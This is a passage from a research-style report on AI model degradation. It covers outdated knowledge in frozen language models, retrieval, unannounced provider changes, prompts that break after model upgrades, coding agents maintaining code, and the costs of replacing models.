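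The European Union's AI Act goes further on monitoring by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. A system that keeps learning in use does not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider specified in the first one. The Act originally set many of these duties to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

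Evidence about what works has not kept up with the rules. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but they contained little evidence from systems in routine care and no standard for how large a decline should prompt action.

### Coding agents as maintainers

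AI agents that write and modify code could make upkeep cheaper. Sawada and colleagues looked for signs of this in 100 popular open-source projects. They compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people over the same period and followed every file for at least six months.

| | Files written by agents | Files written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes per file | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Changes made by people | 83% | 93% |
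| Changes that fixed bugs | 12% | 17% |
| Changes that added features | 22% | 15% |

The agents' files received slightly fewer changes overall, and about half as many in the first month. This doesn't prove that their code was better because, as Sawada and colleagues note, developers may have avoided files they didn't understand, and some files may not have been in active use. They also cite an earlier study in which adopting agents sped up development at first but raised code complexity by 41% over the longer term. That would be an example of the harmful changes Parnas described.

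The study probably overstates how much of the maintenance people did by themselves. It counted a change as an agent's only if it came from an agent's own account, so if a developer used an agent and submitted the result from their own account, the change counted as human. The agents wrote these files between December 2024 and July 2025, and later agents are far more capable.

None of this measures the upkeep of trained models. Agents could plausibly write glue code, repair data pipelines and test new models. If they cut the cost of retraining from 20,000 to 5,000, the best retraining interval in the earlier example would fall from 6.3 months to 3.2. But agents could not make outcomes arrive sooner. With a three-month label delay, the total monthly cost would fall from 9,325 to 6,162, and the delay would account for almost half of the remaining cost.

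## Large language models and products built on them

A company that builds a product on a large language model usually rents the model from a provider, which can change or withdraw it, whereas a hospital that owns its risk model decides when to retrain it. Large language models learn to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, and the same weights can translate letters, write code or answer legal questions. This breadth might protect them from degrading, because a single change in the world affects only a small part of what they do.

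Users who complain that language models get worse may mean different problems. A frozen model's knowledge can go out of date, a provider can change the model behind an unchanged name, and a product's prompts (the written instructions it sends to the model) and tools can stop working with a new model. Only out-of-date knowledge is degradation in the strict sense, because it can affect a model that nobody has changed.

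### What a frozen model doesn't know

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest text in its training data. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a language model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained another model on the same amount of text, including some from the test years. They measured

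perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words.

The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection (21.3 instead of 18.4). The gap widened over the two years. A model with 60% more weights had lower perplexity, but it became outdated just as fast.

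The outdated model did worst on new or newly common words, such as "Novichok", but it could learn them from earlier text in the same article. When one of these words first appeared in an article, perplexity was 695. On the second appearance, it was 76 if the first was still within the text the model could use, and 2,719 if not.

Recent models show a similar difference between recall and reading. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked models for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies and accepted answers within five cents or 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge started to become sparse, and 31% of the time for results published after its knowledge ended. On the same questions, accuracy fell by only about 9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model included to check question difficulty.

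Li and colleagues also gave the models each company's recent accounts and guidance and asked them to forecast the next quarter's earnings. Sol's average error rose from 0.14% of the share price to 0.30% in the later quarters, but the older model's error rose by about as much, so there was no clear sign that Sol's outdated knowledge hurt its forecasts. However, some of the documents predated Sol's knowledge cutoff, so a full test would need to use only later documents.

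Memorized data can also inflate a model's test results before deployment. When Li and colleagues had four models rank US shares and funds by expected return, the rank correlation with actual returns, measured relative to the older model, fell by an average of 0.33 after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In the Chinese market, the average fall was only 0.05 and not statistically significant. The models had probably memorized some of the earlier US price movements. A bank that tested them on past years would see performance drop in live use, even though the models had lost no forecasting ability. Random splits inflated the test results of malware detectors in much the same way.

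### Why the drop can be sharp or gradual

These studies compare how well models answer questions about different dates, not how well the same model performs as it ages. A frozen model can answer a question about 2020 as well today as it did last year. Its overall accuracy falls only if users ask more about things that have changed since training.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about facts that haven't changed and 20% about facts that have, and that 3% of changeable facts change each month. After a year 31% of them have changed, and after two years 52%.

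| Share of questions about changeable facts | When new | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (such as a translation service) | 90% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| 20% (such as a general assistant) | 90% | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| 100% (such as a directory of officials) | 90% | 68.6% | 53.7% |

The same weights would therefore seem stable to one user and badly degraded to another.

A model's knowledge can decline in stages or drop well before its stated cutoff. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked many models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 for events until late 2024, close to its stated cutoff, and then dropped sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's downloadable models,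 dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff, so a user who relied on the stated cutoff would have overestimated its knowledge.

The models also failed in different ways. After its last break, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, which at least warns the user. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, and the answers it gave were often wrong.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on medical guidelines declined roughly linearly from older to newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. A likely reason is that people keep writing about a guideline for years after its publication, so training data contain much less about recent ones.

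Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) produced the longest series in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, using 31,510 questions they generated from daily news. Averaged across models, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of 2020 to 50.7% at the end of 2024, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Most models did somewhat worse on later questions even when they received the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations of language were out of date.

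This conflicts with the results for supplied documents in *FinCutBench*, which are more convincing on this point because they include a check on difficulty. Dai and colleagues had no such check, and they changed the models that wrote the questions in late 2024. Accuracy also began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the tested models, although their cutoffs ranged from that month to July 2024. Harder questions or a shortage of later text in the training data could explain this.

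Whether a model's performance appears to decline after its training cutoff also depends on the form of the question. *Test of Time* (2025) used language models to write questions based on research papers from a 26-month period, and eight leading models did no worse on papers published after their cutoffs. Fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers did show a decline. Filling in a blank probably depends more on having seen the original text.

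Outdated knowledge can also harm tasks that seem to have little to do with current events, such as checking whether citations are genuine. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models on this task. For four of the nine models in one comparison, the share of genuine citations flagged as false was 35 to 62 percentage points higher for recent papers, because these models tended to treat unfamiliar papers as invented. The size of the effect is uncertain, since rewording the prompt alone moved the false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points. But if such a checker were never changed, it would raise more false alarms each year as authors cited newer papers.

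### Looking up the answer

Most products can now search the web or consult a database, which lets them use information from after the cutoff. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed since mid-February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German laws amended after November 2024, and legal experts checked them. These are the shares of correct answers:

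| Questions and model | From memory | With web search | With the right laws supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts, GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% | 94% | – |
| Changed laws, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Changed laws, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |

The figures for models answering from memory are low by design, because every question concerned something that had changed. They show how badly a model can fail on such questions, not how often users ask them.

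One of the legal questions concerns a tenant who objects to an eviction by email. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed, but since January 2025 an email has been enough, which is an example of concept drift. Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have been right about half the time. ChatGPT-5.1 did worse than that because it often confidently applied the old rule, and none of its answers from memory got full marks for reasoning.

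Giving the model the current law removes most of the concept drift. The right answer to "Is the email valid?" changed in 2025, but the right answer to "Is it valid under this text?" did not. The input changes instead, and a model that interprets text well can handle a new one. This is probably why general-purpose models can stay useful for longer than a risk score, which can only take in a new rule through a change to its weights.

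The model still has to find and use the right text. In live searches, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 54% of the time without opening a page. In one case, five months after Enrique Lores took over as head of PayPal, it confirmed that Alex Chriss held the job, citing an outdated page on the company's own site. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model set-ups identical search results, answers based only on the short extracts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

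Outdated knowledge in a model's weights can also override current information in its prompt. When Walters and colleagues put the current Wikipedia page in the prompt, gemma-4-31b stopped endorsing outdated claims about footballers, but the smaller qwen3-8b still endorsed 8 of 49. In the cases they examined where qwen3-8b gave the wrong club despite having the page, the new club ranked higher partway through the model's computation, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

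Web search can lead a model to use current law when a lawyer needs the law that applied at the time of an event. On such questions, ChatGPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time from its training alone, 47% with web search and 73% with the statutes filtered by date. A database that records when each law was in force therefore seems better than general search, but someone has to maintain it.

### A different model under the same name

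The best-known evidence that a language model had "got worse" came from comparing two versions of the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first edition of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. The share it identified correctly fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

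AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the test, which used only prime numbers, could not distinguish mathematical ability from a habit of giving the same answer. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a collapse in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. If the results for the primes were unchanged, the March version must have classified about 70% of the composite numbers correctly, so it did not simply answer "prime" every time. The March version scored only 60% without an instruction to reason step by step. The June version mostly did not follow that instruction, and its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March.

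The criticism was therefore right about the original test but too strong in suggesting that both versions were only guessing. However, a model can have an ability without using it in response to a particular prompt. Writing in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) saw no evidence of lost ability and thought users needed slightly different prompts. The revised test shows that performance fell for that prompt, but not whether another prompt could have restored it.

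Some complaints may not reflect any change. Willison (2023), a software developer, suspected that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more concerned that OpenAI published too little about its updates for developers to build dependable products.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled with different dates. Later researchers looked for unannounced changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) and recorded each model's probabilities for possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps.

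In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, an average of about one per monitored endpoint every 14 months. At that rate OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about six changes, but they had none, which was probably not luck. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. Anyone can keep an exact copy of such a model, but a company that rents it from a host can't control the host's copy.

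The method can't show whether a change did any harm, or whether the cause was the model, the serving software or the hardware. It also works only where the provider returns probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this restriction with prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two replies, so that even a tiny change can alter which one it gives. The paper also describes three incidents in 2025 in which someone altered the hidden instructions given to Grok on the social network X. Such edits can suddenly change a chatbot's behaviour even if its weights stay the same.

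### Prompts and tools that no longer fit

A product usually passes the model's reply to other software, which expects a particular format. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve 50 programming problems and return only the code. The June version often added marks that display code neatly on a web page but prevent it from running.

| Version of GPT-4 | Correct when run exactly as returned | Correct after removing the extra text |
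|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| June 2023 | 10% | 70% |

A product that ran the replies directly would have lost most of its value when the model changed, although the new model probably wrote better code. A programmer could have fixed the product by stripping out the marks. With only 50 problems, the rise from 52% to 70% could be partly chance, but the fall to 10% is far too large for chance to explain.

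Model upgrades can also improve products. Chen and colleagues tested an agent built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. With the March version of GPT-4, only 1.2% of its answers matched the reference answers, partly because the toolkit often couldn't read the model's replies. With the June version, 37.8% matched. With GPT-3.5, the share fell by almost 9 percentage points between the March and June versions.

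Developers adjust their prompts to one model's quirks, much as the delivery-time model had learned to compensate for a faulty map. A better model without those quirks can make the adjustments useless or harmful. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that people have to write their prompts differently when a model changes.

A forced migration happens when a provider retires a model and its customers have to move to another by a set date. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, describes changing the model and the prompts at the same time as the riskiest approach, because a team then can't tell which change caused a fault. It recommends testing each change separately and then both together. The advice is sensible, but the guide offers no measurements. Published figures on how many hours migrations take, or how many products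 get worse afterwards, are hard to find. The 2023 tests of GPT-4 remain the clearest evidence that upgrades can break prompts.

### Replacing a model before it decays

Some people argue that decay hardly matters now, because users will replace a language model long before it declines. Estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) suggest that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 each year, depending on the test and the level.

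Suppose a company spends 10,000 a month on a model, and moving to a new one costs 20,000 in testing and revised prompts. If prices fall tenfold in a year, an equally capable model would cost 1,000 a month. The company would save 9,000 a month and recover the cost of moving in just over two months, so it would switch even if the old model had not declined. A small firm that spends 100 a month would save only 90 and need more than 18 years to recover the same cost. It has little reason to move until its provider retires the model or the answers become noticeably outdated.

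Replacing a model doesn't keep knowledge fully current, either. According to the dates in *FinCutBench*, providers released models about three to eight months after their stated knowledge cutoffs. With a lag of four months, a company that switches every year would use a model whose knowledge is between 4 and 16 months old, or 10 months on average. Switching every six months would reduce the average only to 7 months.

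A good objection to the argument is that each replacement brings its own untested shift. The inputs may stay the same, but the model's outputs change, so the software and staff that depend on them face a new distribution. A benchmark score can hide these changes. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 points between March and June 2023, but 12% of its answers changed.

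Before switching models, the owner can run the old and new ones on the same saved cases and compare the results. This gives a planned replacement an important advantage over slow decay, since nobody can test a model on next year's cases. The owner loses that advantage if the provider changes the model without notice or retires the old one before testing is finished.

The argument also applies mainly to general-purpose models. Cheaper language models don't give a hospital a better estimate of its own patients' risk of kidney injury. Someone still has to collect recent outcomes and train or recalibrate a model on them.

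### Where language models fit among the three views

Frozen language models best fit the view that decline depends on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost two-thirds of its accuracy at recalling company earnings, but its forecasts from supplied documents worsened no more than those of an older model. The view that decline is normal holds for unaided recall, because a frozen model has no information about events after its training ended. That view is much less convincing for tasks that supply the relevant facts, though few studies have tested such tasks over several years.

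Software aging describes products built on large language models better than it describes the models themselves. An update that changes the output format a product relies on can break the product, like a change to any other component that someone else maintains. A provider's repeated adjustments can also make a model worse, but the comparison of two GPT-4 versions can't show whether the damage builds up as Parnas described.

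A long-run test could use a model with public weights. Researchers would keep an exact copy on their own computers for at least three years, with the same serving software, and restart it regularly so that memory leaks don't distort the results. Every six months, they would test it on new questions about recent facts, first without the relevant documents and then with them, and on tasks whose answers don't depend on the date, such as new arithmetic problems. About 4,000 questions of each type each time would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88%.

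The latest commercial models would be a poor comparison, because they improve for reasons unrelated to newer data. The researchers would instead have to retrain the same design on more recent text, as Lazaridou and colleagues did on a small scale. If the frozen model fell steadily behind the retrained one on every type of task, that would favour the view that degradation is normal, whereas falling behind only when answering from memory would favour the view that degradation depends on the task.

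To test the software view, researchers could follow a few hundred products built on rented models, randomly assigning half to adopt each new model version on release and half to keep the old one for as long as the provider offered it. They would record every failure, its cause and the hours spent repairing it. If the products that upgraded needed more repairs, changes to the model would be the greater burden. If those on the old version slowly fell behind, they would be aging through lack of movement.
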